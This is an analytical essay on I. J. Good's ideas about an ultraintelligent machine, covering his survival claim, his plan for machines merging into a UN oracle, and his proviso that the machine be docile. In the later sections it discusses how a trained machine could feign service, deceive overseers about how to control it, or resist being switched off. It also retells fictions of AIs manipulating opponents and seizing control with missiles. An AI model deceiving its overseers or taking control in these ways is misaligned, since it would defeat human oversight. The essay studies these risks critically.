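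Good's 1965 paper doesn't mention Bletchley, but the work there was secret, so he would have left it out whether or not it had inspired him. The omission is therefore almost no evidence either way.

Good's wartime mathematics did get into the paper. He explained in 1979 that the kind of quantity he used in his theory of recall is closely related to weight of evidence, which is the difference between two such quantities, one for each of two rival hypotheses. When he suggested that a brain might add up clues through its connections, he was describing roughly what the clerks of Hut 8 had done on paper. This mathematics from his codebreaking with Turing contributed directly to the theory of the brain, but not to the survival claim.

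### The Perceptron

Good was free to talk about Bletchley by the time of his 1993 interview with Banks, but he still traced the paper to Hebb's book and the Perceptron. He thought neural networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine, because so many of their parts worked at the same time.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had invented the Perceptron, a machine meant to learn to tell shapes apart without a program describing them. Its input was a grid of points, each on or off. Random connections led from the grid to a layer of units, and from there to a few outputs. When the machine gave the right answer, the experimenter strengthened the units that had produced it. After many examples, it was supposed to respond correctly to new shapes.

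IBM asked Good to evaluate Rosenblatt's perceptron while he was a consultant there for a few weeks. Barrat dates this to 1960, but Good had already lectured on the machine at an IBM laboratory on 17 December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good is fairly hard on Rosenblatt. He reports that Rosenblatt had said his new mathematical work replaced the old and was also incorrect. Good could find no proper account of the experiments, only a rumour that the machine could tell squares from circles. He lists Rosenblatt's first main contribution as choosing a good name and getting a lot of publicity, which had helped to attract a $100,000 grant. Good still supported further work on artificial neurons.

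Good describes the intelligence explosion on the last page of the lecture. He supposes that a good enough machine might cost $100 million, and that its owners could then use it to design a better one. He guesses that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. He does not mention Turing or the war.

In his 1958 lecture, Good expected that no artificial brain would be very useful until it was near a critical size, after which there would soon be a great many excellent ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He already had the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he wanted more time to prepare for it. By April 1963 he was writing that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent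 machine early. The war cannot easily explain this change, since it had ended thirteen years before the lecture.

### The argument from wartime precedent

Barrat traces Good's hope that a machine would save humanity to the war, but concedes that there is no "straight conceptual line" from Bletchley Park to the intelligence explosion, only a winding one with many influences. This qualified claim is reasonable and has some support.

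In a 2006 memoir, quoted by Zabell, Good recalled the feeling that the codebreakers were helping "to save much of the world (including Germany) from heinous tyranny", and he called this a hard act to follow. He was also Jewish, and his father had left the Russian Empire to escape its pogroms and military service, so he had personal reasons to take the danger from Germany seriously. He had also learned from Colossus that a machine most experts expected to fail could be ready in time to be useful. This history might well have made him quicker than others to look to a machine for help.

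Historians disagree about how much the codebreaking achieved. Barrat writes that it probably shortened the war by two to four years, without giving a source. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran and the official historian of British wartime intelligence, gave the same range in a 1993 Cambridge lecture. He reasoned that without codebreaking the Allies could not have landed in Normandy until 1946 at the earliest. Others credit it with less. John Keegan, in *Intelligence in War* (2003), argued that knowing the enemy's plans rarely decides a war without the force to act on them. Clay Blair, in *Hitler's U-Boat War* (1996), argued that the submarines never came close to cutting Britain off, which would mean the codebreakers helped avert a smaller threat. Hinsley's estimate is also hard to reconcile with the atomic bomb, which the United States had ready by the summer of 1945 and might have used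 against Germany.

Good's own beliefs matter more to Barrat's argument, and Good was fairly cautious. Barrat quotes him as saying he would not claim that Turing's work had won the war, but that Britain might have lost it without Turing. In the memoir, Good wrote that the codebreakers had helped "substantially, and perhaps critically".

The precedent looks weaker given what the machines did. Colossus attacked the teleprinter cipher and played no part in breaking Enigma, although Barrat describes it as the last in a series of machines for finding Enigma settings. It arrived less than eighteen months before Germany surrendered. For his first two years Good worked with bombes and sheets of paper, so if machines saved Britain in the Atlantic, they were mostly electromechanical ones. All these machines did narrow jobs that people had already worked out how to do. They also helped one side defeat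 the other, whereas a nuclear war might destroy both sides, and reading the enemy's messages faster would not necessarily prevent such a war.

Good could have drawn the comparison himself once the secrecy had ended, but he did not do so in his interview with Banks or in the part of the 1998 note that Barrat prints, where he connects the survival claim with the Cold War. This is modest evidence against Barrat's suggestion, because Good liked to trace the origins of his ideas and often told interviewers who had thought of something first. The war may have given him confidence in machines, but the danger he wanted an ultraintelligent machine to address arose after it.

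## How was the machine supposed to prevent a war?

The 1965 paper has almost nothing on how the machine would prevent a war. Good mentions no treaty, institution or policy that it would bring about. His 1962 chapter on the social implications of artificial intelligence comes much closer to an answer. He starts with a machine that designs its successor and reaches world government within a few short paragraphs.

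The chapter is from an anthology that Good edited. He and his colleagues collected and refereed its papers during 1961, so he probably wrote his own then, about a year before the Cuban missile crisis. Tensions were already high. Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna in June 1961 and parted in disagreement over Berlin, East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August, and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in September.

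### From science to politics

In the first stage, the intelligence explosion, science would speed up enormously. Good expected medicine and information retrieval to make "giant strides every month", and thought human scientists might have to take a secondary role.

In the second stage the machines give political and economic advice. Good writes that they would need to do this to make up for the overpopulation and unemployment they would cause, a reason unrelated to war. They would also have to be properly "motivated". He considers the objection that a machine cannot have motives because it feels no pleasure or pain, and replies that homing missiles behave as if they had motives and that machines might have feelings.

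Good argued that people would listen if the suggestions were sensible and the machines came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". The world, he said, would then at last have an effective deus ex machina. He used the phrase "deus ex machina" again in the 1965 paper, so he may still have been thinking of a political adviser when he wrote it.

In the third stage the machines combine. They could exchange information much faster than the members of a committee can talk, so it would be economical for several to act as one. Good leaves it to the machines to work out how to combine. If they are connected closely enough, he says, whether they are one machine or several is a matter of definition. He thinks separate machines might come into conflict, so there should sooner or later be only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations.

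If the first two machines are American and Russian, Good thinks they need not fight. They could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He calls this "a possible route to world government" and ends with "Oracles of the world unite!", a play on the slogan of the *Communist Manifesto*.

The conflict Good mentions here is between the machines. He never mentions nuclear weapons in the chapter, and he treats world government as a welcome side effect of stopping the machines from fighting each other. The reader has to infer that two countries under one government would have no reason to fire missiles at each other.

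### The date and the cost

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, twenty years after his 1958 lecture at IBM. He seems to have based the date on the estimate he gave in that lecture but left out the range, which would have been 1972 to 1988.

Good gave a margin of error for the cost. Scanned copies of the book garble the figure, but the most likely reading is 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. That range includes the $100 million he had suggested at IBM.

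Good thought his estimate of $500 million was high and explained it by the size of the brain. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. He added that he might have overestimated, since electronic components would work about a million times as fast as neurons. The estimate works out to five cents per neuron. In the 1965 paper he tried ten dollars per neuron, 200 times as much, so he had not settled on a price.

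"It would be cheap at the price," Good wrote, and for a superpower it would have been. The United States was spending around $50 billion a year on defence, so $500 million was less than four days' worth. The United Nations, which Good wanted to control the oracle, could not have afforded to build it, because $500 million was about six years of its regular budget, which was roughly $80 million a year. A government would have had to pay for the oracle and then give it to the UN.

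### Would governments take the advice?

Good's remark about boxes is a joke, but he was also seriously suggesting that a machine could acquire the status that scientists lacked. People often judge advice by the adviser's status, and a scientist with a sensible proposal for disarmament may get nowhere because no minister has to listen to him.

The machine's record would give governments a better reason to listen. By the time it offered political advice, it would already have cured diseases and solved famous problems in science. A president who had seen this might also trust its advice on Berlin. Good puts the scientific advances first, which fits this explanation, though he does not give it himself.

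Even a good adviser can only help people get what they want. In 1961 the American and Soviet governments both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but each also wanted to keep its allies, its form of government and its influence in Germany. No discovery could have given both of them all of Berlin. A machine could find compromises that people had missed and show each side that it had misjudged the other. But a government could still ignore the machine's advice on ending a dispute and use its other advice to try to win.

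Each government would also distrust a machine that its enemy had built. This is the best argument for putting the oracle under the United Nations, but the Soviet Union did not regard United Nations officials as neutral. Khrushchev wanted to replace the Secretary-General with a committee of three, one of them from the communist countries, and in 1961 he told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. He is unlikely to have accepted that a machine could be neutral, especially one made in America.

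Good's associate editor, Alan Mayne, warned in a note to the chapter that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them. He was thinking of research into telepathy and similar subjects. The warning applies at least as well to peace, because the obstacle may be that people want incompatible things, which more intelligence does not change.

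### Why would enemy machines merge?

Good gives only one reason for the machines to combine, which is that a single machine is more economical than several. This is a sound reason if the two machines have the same aims. But if the American machine serves Americans and the Russian one serves Russians, the machines also have to agree on what the combined machine will do.

Good could have used a stronger argument. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 units to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 30 units by fighting. Each can then expect 50 − 30 = 20 units from a war, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 20. Losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than 30, which widens the range of divisions that both would prefer to fighting.

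The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why countries ever fight if such bargains exist. One reason he gave is that each side knows its own strength and determination better than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate them. Another is that neither side can commit itself to keeping the bargain when circumstances change. Machines might handle both problems better. They could show each other their programs, which human leaders cannot do with their minds. They could also hand over their powers to a jointly built successor that would carry out the agreed terms, so that neither could quietly go back on the deal later.

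Even so, each machine would have to check that the program it was shown was the one running at the other end. Over a satellite link, the American machine would receive only what the Soviet side chose to send. It would be extremely good at detecting tricks but could still be fooled, because the Soviet machine would be extremely good at devising them. Inspectors would probably have to visit both sites, and the two governments could not agree on inspections for missiles.

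The machines' owners could also block the merger. A defence ministry that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a machine to protect the country would treat its decision to merge with the enemy's machine as a serious fault, and could refuse to connect the satellite link. The merger therefore needs either the consent of both governments, which would already have to be ready for a settlement, or machines that can merge without that consent. In the second case, it is hard to see how the United Nations would control the result.

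A machine too selfish to design its own replacement might still agree to merge with another, since it would gain all the other's equipment. But each would want to be the one to absorb the other.

### While only one side has a machine

Good's merger starts with two machines, one in each country, but one would presumably be built first. If science then advanced greatly every month, a rival a year behind might never catch up. The leading country would have little need to bargain, and the other would have a reason to attack or sabotage the leader's machine while it still could.

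The closest precedent is the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country that had one from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. It did not use its bombs to conquer the Soviet Union, which is somewhat reassuring, but it also failed to turn its lead into a lasting agreement. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher who hated war, could see the attraction of using such a lead before it disappeared. He suggested at the time that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy.

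The comparison probably understates the problem. The United States had only a handful of bombs at first, and it could not use them to design better ones. An ultraintelligent machine would presumably be put to work on weapons, missile defences and ways of finding submarines. Any of these might convince one side that it could win a war, or the other that it was about to lose one. Good's first stage could therefore raise the risk of war before his third stage could lower it.

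A machine with the right motives might avoid this by advising its owners to share it, and Good's condition that the machines be properly motivated could cover such a case. But the people who chose the motives would work for one of the two governments.

### The plans of diplomats and world federalists

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. Neither side would accept the other's order, and the plan was never adopted.

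Good's oracle under the United Nations resembles Baruch's authority, since both put a dangerous technology under one international body so that countries do not compete for it. Baruch's proposal was much more detailed, with rules about ownership, inspection and penalties, but it still failed because countries disagreed about who should give up what, and when. Good does not say when a country would hand over its machine, or what would make it do so. His plan may improve on Baruch's by having the machines negotiate the terms, but their governments would still have to honour them.

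World government was a familiar idea. Emery Reves's bestseller *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), which Einstein recommended, argued that separate sovereign states make war inevitable. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a revised United Nations charter in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). It provided for complete disarmament in stages and a world police force of several hundred thousand. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators issued a joint statement of principles for general disarmament, which included an international peace force. They could not agree whether inspectors should check the weapons that each side kept as well as those it destroyed.

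Two other schemes of this kind appear in the anthology just before Good's chapter. In the first, Good (1962) suggests in *The Scientist Speculates* that world government might come about peacefully if the rulers of all nations lived together in Geneva and became friends. A permanent team of psychologists would keep them happy, and they would attend their parliaments by television, on a screen whose picture grew larger and whose sound grew louder whenever the members became too noisy. In the second, Eric Walker proposes giving the oceans to the United Nations, which had no territory of its own. The UN could sell fishing rights, use the money to pay for a fleet, and gradually build up an international police force.

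Walker at least explains where the United Nations would get money and force. Good's two schemes rely on persuasion, through friendship in Geneva and through impressive machines in the chapter. That is a weakness in a plan to prevent war, because a government that feels seriously threatened may stop listening. Even a single world government would need to prevent civil wars, which the United States government failed to do in 1861.

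### Two fictional versions

Science fiction writers had thought about machines and politics in more detail than most engineers. In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey for the magazine *Computers and Automation*, Ascher (1962) found that such stories were valuable mainly for their concern with the social and moral side of new technology, rather than for their forecasts. Two stories are especially useful here because their writers had to decide how a machine would get people to obey.

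In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, four Machines manage the economies of the four regions of a united Earth, and war has ended. Then a canal falls behind schedule and a mine produces too little. The World Co-ordinator suspects that people who dislike the Machines are ignoring the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines have allowed for this disobedience and are arranging minor losses that push their opponents out of important jobs. They do this because they must not let humanity come to harm, and losing the Machines would harm it.

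Asimov's Machines don't need impressive boxes, because they achieve their aims even when people reject their advice. The drawback is that people can no longer decide mankind's future or fully understand where it is going. Calvin thinks this may be wonderful, but the Co-ordinator is horrified. Asimov also starts with the world already united, so his story doesn't show two armed enemies having to accept the Machines.

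Good knew at least some of Asimov's writing, since the anthology reprints an Asimov article on very short intervals of time. The chapter contains no sign that Good had this story in mind.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the Americans give control of their nuclear missiles to a computer called Colossus, so that no human weakness can interfere with deterrence. Colossus soon reports that the Russians have a similar machine, Guardian. The two machines demand a connection, exchange mathematics that their designers soon cannot follow, and begin to act as one. When the governments cut the line, the machines fire missiles until it is restored. The combined machine then takes over the world. It promises peace and an end to hunger and disease, and threatens to destroy cities if people disobey.

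This is almost exactly Good's third stage. The novel was published four years after his chapter, though there is no evidence that Jones had read it. The shared name must be a coincidence too, unless Jones had heard a well-kept secret, because the government had not yet admitted that Good's wartime Colossus existed. In the 1970 film of the novel, the machine tells its designer that people will come to regard it with respect, awe and love. In a line Barrat quotes from the 1965 paper, Good expected the machines to be "feared and respected, and perhaps even loved".

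Jones's machine prevents war between the superpowers because it controls the missiles, a power Good never gives his oracle. A machine that only gives advice might be safe but easy to ignore, while one that can enforce peace could rule everyone, including the United Nations.

### How much of it was a joke?

The book's subtitle is *An Anthology of Partly-Baked Ideas*. In its first pages, Good defines a partly-baked idea as a speculation, a new question, a suggested experiment, a stimulating analogy or, rarely, a classification, none of which has to be a joke. He also says that "it is often better to be stimulating and wrong than boring and right", so readers should not expect a finished plan.

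Laussy describes the contents as a mixture of crazy ideas, jokes and occasional "dead serious" work, such as the physicist Eugene Wigner's paper on the mind and quantum theory, which physicists still discuss. Gelman (2025), in *I. J. Good corner*, counts twenty articles on extrasensory perception, which Good included "with some trepidation". Gelman also picks out a piece by the economist Wassily Leontief, who thought the East was gaining on the West because the Russians co-ordinated their economy better. So at least one other contributor took the contest between the superpowers seriously.

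Good even supplied a formula for the greatest length an idea deserves:

maximum number of words = 10^(9px/2)

Here p is how well baked the idea is and x is its importance, from 0 to 1. The chapter on artificial intelligence has about 1,300 words without its notes, so by this rule px must be at least 0.69. For the Geneva scheme, which has about 230 words, the minimum is only 0.52. Good said that px rarely exceeded 7/9, or 0.78, anywhere in the book. The formula is partly a joke, but it suggests that he rated the chapter fairly highly.

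Good's later writing is better evidence of which parts he meant seriously. He repeated the explosion argument in the 1965 paper with the same confidence, so he clearly meant that part. The "press-button peace" he discussed in 1970 sounds like a more modest version of the 1962 scheme, with governments still in charge. The boxes and the slogan are jokes. The merger seems to fall between a joke and a serious proposal. Good wrote that the machines would "presumably" agree to it and called it only a "possible" route to world government, and he did not work out this hopeful idea.

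Two items after the chapter, Good has a short piece on whether people who want to maximise pleasure should breed billions of rats and give each a machine that stimulates the pleasure centres of its brain. He thinks the absurdity of this refutes their theory. He suggests instead that the basic principle of social ethics should perhaps be to maximise the chance that the human race is immortal. He ends the suggestion with a question mark and does not connect it with intelligent machines. In the draft of April 1963, he gave human survival as the reason for building one.

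## How did Good weigh the machine's value against its danger?

In the 1965 paper, Good estimated the machine's value in money and concluded that even a tiny chance of building it would justify spending a great deal. He counted only the benefit, though he admitted in the same passage that the machine might do harm instead. Including that harm can reverse his conclusion.

### The megakeynes

Good starts from an estimate by an author named Carter that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Keynes had argued in the 1930s that governments could shorten slumps by spending more, and many followed his advice after the Second World War. Good jokingly defines a unit, the keynes, as 10¹¹ pounds, which was roughly three times Britain's annual output when he was writing.

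Good says an ultraintelligent machine is "by definition" worth far more than Keynes. He thinks it might not be extravagant to value the machine at a megakeynes, a million times Keynes's value, because it will also give mankind a good chance of surviving indefinitely. A megakeynes is 10¹⁷ pounds, or about £30 million for every person alive in 1963.

The figure looks less absurd if it includes future generations. If mankind lasts another million years, with three billion people alive at any time and each living for seventy years, about 43 trillion people are still to come, and a megakeynes is only about £2,300 for each of them. Good does not make this calculation, but he probably had future people in mind, since he was valuing indefinite survival.

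Good is wrong to say "by definition," though. He defines the machine by its intellectual ability, which doesn't determine its value to the world, since a brilliant poisoner does more harm than good.

### A chance of one in a billion

Good doubted that anyone would provide more than about a millikeynes, which is 10⁸ pounds, or £100 million. To find out whether this would be money well spent, he multiplies the machine's value by the chance of success. This is the standard method for decisions under uncertainty, and he endorses it later in the paper, with an allowance for the cost of thinking. The project breaks even when

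chance of success × 10¹⁷ = 10⁸

so the chance has to be 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

Good gives his own figure for this chance, but an online transcription of the paper shows it as "108", with a note to check the superscript. No probability can be as large as 10⁸, so the transcriber probably dropped a minus sign, and Good may have printed 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. That is ten times the figure his other numbers imply, so he may have made a mistake or allowed a margin of safety. The last digit is also doubtful, because scanning software easily confuses 3, 8 and 9. An exponent of −9 would match the calculation exactly, while −3 would give one in a thousand, the right answer for a machine worth one keynes instead of a million.

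Good's argument holds under any of these readings, because he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine by the end of the twentieth century.

### Why almost any attempt passes

Suppose an inventor asks for £100 million to build a thinking machine to a design that every expert considers hopeless. On Good's figures, the experts can justify turning him down only if they are sure his chance of success is below one in a billion, and nobody can judge chances that small. In decibans, the logarithmic unit Good used at Bletchley Park, a chance of one in a billion is 90 against, while odds of 50 to 1 against are only 17.

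Good was unusually comfortable with small probabilities. In a book excerpt on Gizmodo, Barrat explains that Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability, because no evidence can ever change the mind of someone who starts from zero. This is sensible and requires no spending, but spending £100 million based on a similar guess is harder to justify, because the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

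Other projects pass the test just as easily. If the survival of mankind is worth a megakeynes, then it is worth spending £100 million on anything that raises the chance of survival by more than one in a billion. Better warning radar or a more reliable telephone line to Moscow would qualify. Good's calculation therefore gives a reason to try to build the machine, but not to put it ahead of everything else, and it falls far short of showing that survival depends on the machine.

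It also assumes that without the £100 million there would be no machine. But Good believed someone would probably build one this century anyway, in which case much of the money's effect would be to get it built sooner. That would be worth a megakeynes only if mankind would otherwise die out before the machine was built.

### "The sign is uncertain"

Good says that the machine is worth far more than Keynes "although the sign is uncertain", conceding that its value could be negative. He also mentions "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". He presents this as the opposite of surviving indefinitely, which suggests something closer to extinction. But he may have meant only that people would have nothing useful to do, since in British English a worker becomes redundant when the job disappears.

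The effect on the calculation is easy to work out. Suppose that a machine that turns out well is worth +10¹⁷ pounds and one that turns out badly is worth −10¹⁷. If q is the chance that it turns out well, a finished machine is worth on average

q × 10¹⁷ − (1 − q) × 10¹⁷ = (2q − 1) × 10¹⁷

The next table shows what this does to the chance of success that would justify spending £100 million.

| Chance that a finished machine turns out well | Average value in pounds | Break-even chance of building it |
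|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10¹⁷ | 1 in a billion |
| 75% | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 500 million |
| 51% | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 20 million |
| 50% | 0 | none |
| 40% | −2 × 10¹⁶ | none |

If q is 51 per cent, almost any attempt is still worth making, but at 50 per cent none is. Below that, more promising projects are worse because they are more likely to produce the machine. Placing a higher value on survival doesn't change this, since it raises the possible loss as much as the possible gain. The decision depends almost entirely on q, which Good doesn't estimate.

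By the same arithmetic, if the chance of building the machine is one half, making it safer by raising q one percentage point is worth 10¹⁵ pounds, or 10,000 keynes. That is ten million times the £100 million Good expected anyone to spend on building it.

Good also leaves the machine's own welfare out of this comparison, though it should count if the machine can suffer. He does ask whether the machine could feel pain, especially if it contained chemical artificial neurons, and whether people should dismantle it when it becomes obsolete.

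### Does the control proviso contradict the survival claim?

According to the survival claim, mankind will not survive without the machine. The control proviso implies that mankind may not survive with it either, if the machine is not docile. Both can be true because the machine can be necessary for survival without being sufficient, just as a patient with a burst appendix may need an operation to live and still die during it.

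If Good was right on both points, people need both the machine and a way to control it. He mentions only the machine in his opening sentence, and he wants it early. This is not a contradiction, but it creates a practical problem. Finding a way to control the machine may take longer than finding a way to build it, so people who hurry to build it in time may have it before they can control it.

Good does not explain why he was in a hurry despite the proviso. He may have thought that a worse danger forced mankind to gamble, been confident that the machine would be docile, or counted on the machine to solve the problem for him.

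### A forced gamble

Suppose that mankind has a 30 per cent chance of surviving without the machine, a 90 per cent chance with a docile one, and no chance with one that gets out of control. Building it is then the better bet if the chance of docility is more than one in three, because a third of 90 per cent is 30 per cent. If mankind's chance without the machine is 80 per cent, the chance of docility has to be at least 89 per cent, so it makes sense to accept more risk from the machine when the outlook without it is worse.

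Taken literally, the survival claim means that mankind has no chance of surviving without the machine. Any chance that the machine would be docile, however small, would then be worth taking. This would fully explain Good's haste, but it would also justify building a machine that was almost certain to destroy everyone, which he surely did not intend. More likely he meant that the outlook without the machine was poor. In that case he needed at least rough figures for the danger of building it, the danger of going without it, and how much of the second danger each year of waiting would bring, but he gives none.

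Good's tone is also too hopeful for a desperate gamble. He looks forward to the machine writing fine prose and poetry at high speed, and he calls it the last invention people need ever make. Someone choosing the lesser of two evils would probably dwell on how bad both were, and would also have a strong reason to improve the odds by working on how to control the machine.

### Confidence in docility

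The word "docile" comes from the Latin for "easily taught", and Good expected people to teach the machine like a child, by reward and punishment. He may have assumed that a machine taught this way would be obedient, leaving no separate problem of control to discuss.

In his 1962 chapter, Good compared a motivated machine to a homing missile. But a missile can chase an aircraft because engineers know how to detect a hot engine, and nobody knows how to detect whether something serves mankind. An instructor can reward only what looks like good service, so a clever machine may learn to appear to serve mankind without having that as its goal.

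Good knew that training would produce machines their makers did not fully understand. In an endnote to the chapter, he suggests that people tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers cannot follow the logic of its decision. He adds that reinforcement, which uses rewards to strengthen successful behaviour, is liable to lead to such decisions. In his IBM lecture, he had suggested that a machine could reward itself whenever it found a better way of classifying its experiences. It could then sometimes improve without making any outward response. Good was interested in this as a way of learning, but it would also leave the instructor with no response to correct.

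The later machines are a bigger problem. Good expects ultraintelligent machines to design all of them, and he declines to guess what principles they will use. The first machine's docility is therefore useful only if it carries over to successors built on principles nobody yet knows. People would also have little time to practise, since he thought a machine of ordinary human intelligence could become ultraintelligent for double the cost.

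Good's cheerful tone still makes more sense if he was confident that the machine would be docile than if he thought people were forced to gamble on it. He cannot have been completely confident, though, since he added the proviso and called the sign uncertain.

### Asking the machine

The proviso supports another explanation. Good writes that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, not that it must be docile enough to obey. A page of quotations at Roanoke College includes Barrat's comment on this: "the machine will have to tell us itself."

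The obvious objection is that this is circular. People ask the machine for advice because they do not know how to control it. They can rely on that advice only if the machine is honest with them, since a dishonest machine's advice would be useless or harmful. But if they could be sure that it was honest, they would already have solved a large part of the problem.

Good's own measure, weight of evidence, shows how weakly a machine's sensible advice would support the belief that it is honest. An honest machine would almost certainly recommend a safety device that seemed sensible, but so would a deceitful machine much cleverer than its questioners. Because the recommendation is about equally probable in either case, its weight of evidence is close to zero decibans. Even if a deceitful machine gave itself away one time in five, a sensible recommendation would be worth only about one deciban.

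Good's position is partly defensible because he requires the machine to be only docile "enough". It need not be perfectly docile as long as it answers this one question truthfully, and its answer might then keep it safe as it became more powerful. Parents do something similar when they ask a truthful child what tempts him to misbehave. The approach works best if people ask early, while the machine is still too limited to deceive them successfully.

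People can also check some kinds of advice without trusting the adviser. At Bletchley Park it did not matter who suggested an Enigma setting, because the right one turned a message into German and a wrong one usually produced nonsense. Advice on controlling a superior mind is harder to test. A control device may work as long as the machine has nothing to gain by defeating it, and people may discover the fault too late to correct it. They could ask two separate machines and compare the answers, but in 1962 Good wanted all such machines to combine into one, which would remove this check.

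Even an honest machine might be unable to explain itself. In the IBM lecture, Good recalls that one of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his old school, though exceptionally intelligent, could not explain how he swam. Good uses this example to distinguish understanding something from merely doing it right. A neural network trained by rewards could likewise serve people well without being able to tell them what keeps it doing so.

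*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) cites Turing's idea of switching off the power as part of an early warning about superintelligence. This method does not depend on the machine's advice. A machine that expected it might take precautions, but people could at least prepare the method and test it on simpler machines before they had an ultraintelligent one. Good does not mention it alongside his proviso about control.

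On the whole, Good seems to have been fairly confident that the first machine would be docile and to have left the rest to the machine. Similarly, in 1962 he left machines to work out how to communicate with one another, and in 1965 he left the design of later machines to earlier ones.

### The warning of 1958

Good saw the danger years before he wrote that mankind needed the machine. In his IBM lecture of December 1958, he named extermination as a possible outcome and said the safeguard was for the machine to aim to serve human beings.

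Good warned of the machine's danger before he claimed that human survival depended on building it, so the control proviso was not an afterthought. His earlier language was also stronger. He had written of "extermination", but by 1965 he wrote that it was uncertain whether the machine's value was positive or negative, and that the human race might be redundant.

Good's remedy also changed. In 1958 people had to give the machine a suitable aim, but by 1965 the machine had to tell them how to control it, which left them much less to do. Choosing an aim in advance avoids the circularity because people don't have to ask the machine how to control it.

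Good's definition of learning in the lecture may explain why he thought a suitable aim would be enough. He says that an organisation with an aim learns if experience leads it to improve its procedure for achieving that aim. In his "learning of type II", it also improves the way it improves the procedure. The aim stays the same in both cases. If machines learned only in these ways, a machine that aimed to serve people would keep that aim however many times it improved.

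But a definition cannot guarantee that a real machine will behave like this. A designer could perhaps write an aim into an ordinary computer program, but Good expected a large network with many random connections, which an instructor would train by rewards. Such a network has no obvious place to write an aim. Any aims it had would come from the training, so people would have to know how to train it before they could give it the right aim.

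The lecture also contains an earlier, more careful version of his thinking about how much to spend on artificial brains. He said that anyone deciding this had to guess the probability of various degrees of success. He thought it "odds on" that someone would develop a really useful artificial brain within a hundred years. He did not yet include the survival of mankind among the benefits.

### How much Good wrote about control

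The proviso is sixteen words long. In the same section of the 1965 paper, Good writes more than a hundred words about connecting artificial neurons by miniature radio, and over 150 about a version of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces. The shuffling gives 1,440 starting positions, so a computer cannot win by memorising openings. The theory of the brain takes up tens of pages.

This imbalance is partly excusable. Good was writing for computer specialists, and he had a theory of the brain to offer but no theory of control, which nobody else had either. He was more worried in the 1958 lecture, yet he gave the subject only two sentences at the end, so the length of his discussion is a poor guide to how important he thought the subject was.

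Good's inattention to control is harder to excuse because he had just said that the machine might be worth plus or minus a megakeynes. If so, making its value positive deserves at least as much attention as building it. Immediately after the proviso, Good remarks that people seldom make "this point" outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He may mean the intelligence explosion, the need for control, or both. He then turns to a story about a machine that is afraid of losing its job, which concerns whether the explosion could happen, not how to survive it.

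### Norbert Wiener's advice

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had similar fears but drew a more cautious conclusion. He set it out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science* in May 1960. Good knew Wiener at least slightly, since in the IBM lecture he mentions something Wiener had told him about the history of artificial neurons.

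Wiener rejects the claim that machines cannot be dangerous because they do only what people tell them to do. He points to a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel. He warns that a machine may act so quickly that its operators understand what it is doing too late to stop it. He argues that people who start such a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

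He illustrates this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a magic charm to wish for £200. He gets the money as compensation after his son is killed by machinery at work. The charm grants exactly what he asked for, and he had not thought to ask that nobody be hurt.

Wiener's other example is nuclear war. He imagines a machine that learns to fight a push-button war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the games differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while destroying everything the country cares about, perhaps even the country itself. Wiener thus thought that a badly instructed machine could bring about a nuclear disaster, which is most probably what Good hoped a machine would save mankind from.

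Wiener also doubted that docility and great intelligence go together. A slave-owner wants his slave to be both clever and obedient, but a clever slave sees things his master has missed and may act on them. Wiener suspected that many Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans had controlled their masters' actions instead of obeying them. This doubt conflicts directly with the control proviso, which requires the machine to be far cleverer than any human and still docile.

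Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in an article he called a refutation. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that what it does follows from the intentions of the people who program it. Good was closer to Wiener. In the 1962 chapter, he wrote that the cliché that computers do only what their programs tell them was becoming less convincing. His example was a computer's proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. The proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image, and Good thought it was better than anything the programmers would have come up with themselves.

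Wiener and Good agreed that machines could surprise their makers, but Good found this encouraging, while Wiener saw it as a reason to think hard before starting. They were partly thinking of different machines. Wiener was mostly concerned with fast machines that pursue a fixed purpose too literally, whereas an ultraintelligent machine would presumably understand what people meant by a wish. But a machine could understand what people want without having the goal of providing it, so Wiener's point about the slave would apply even to a machine that never misunderstood an instruction.

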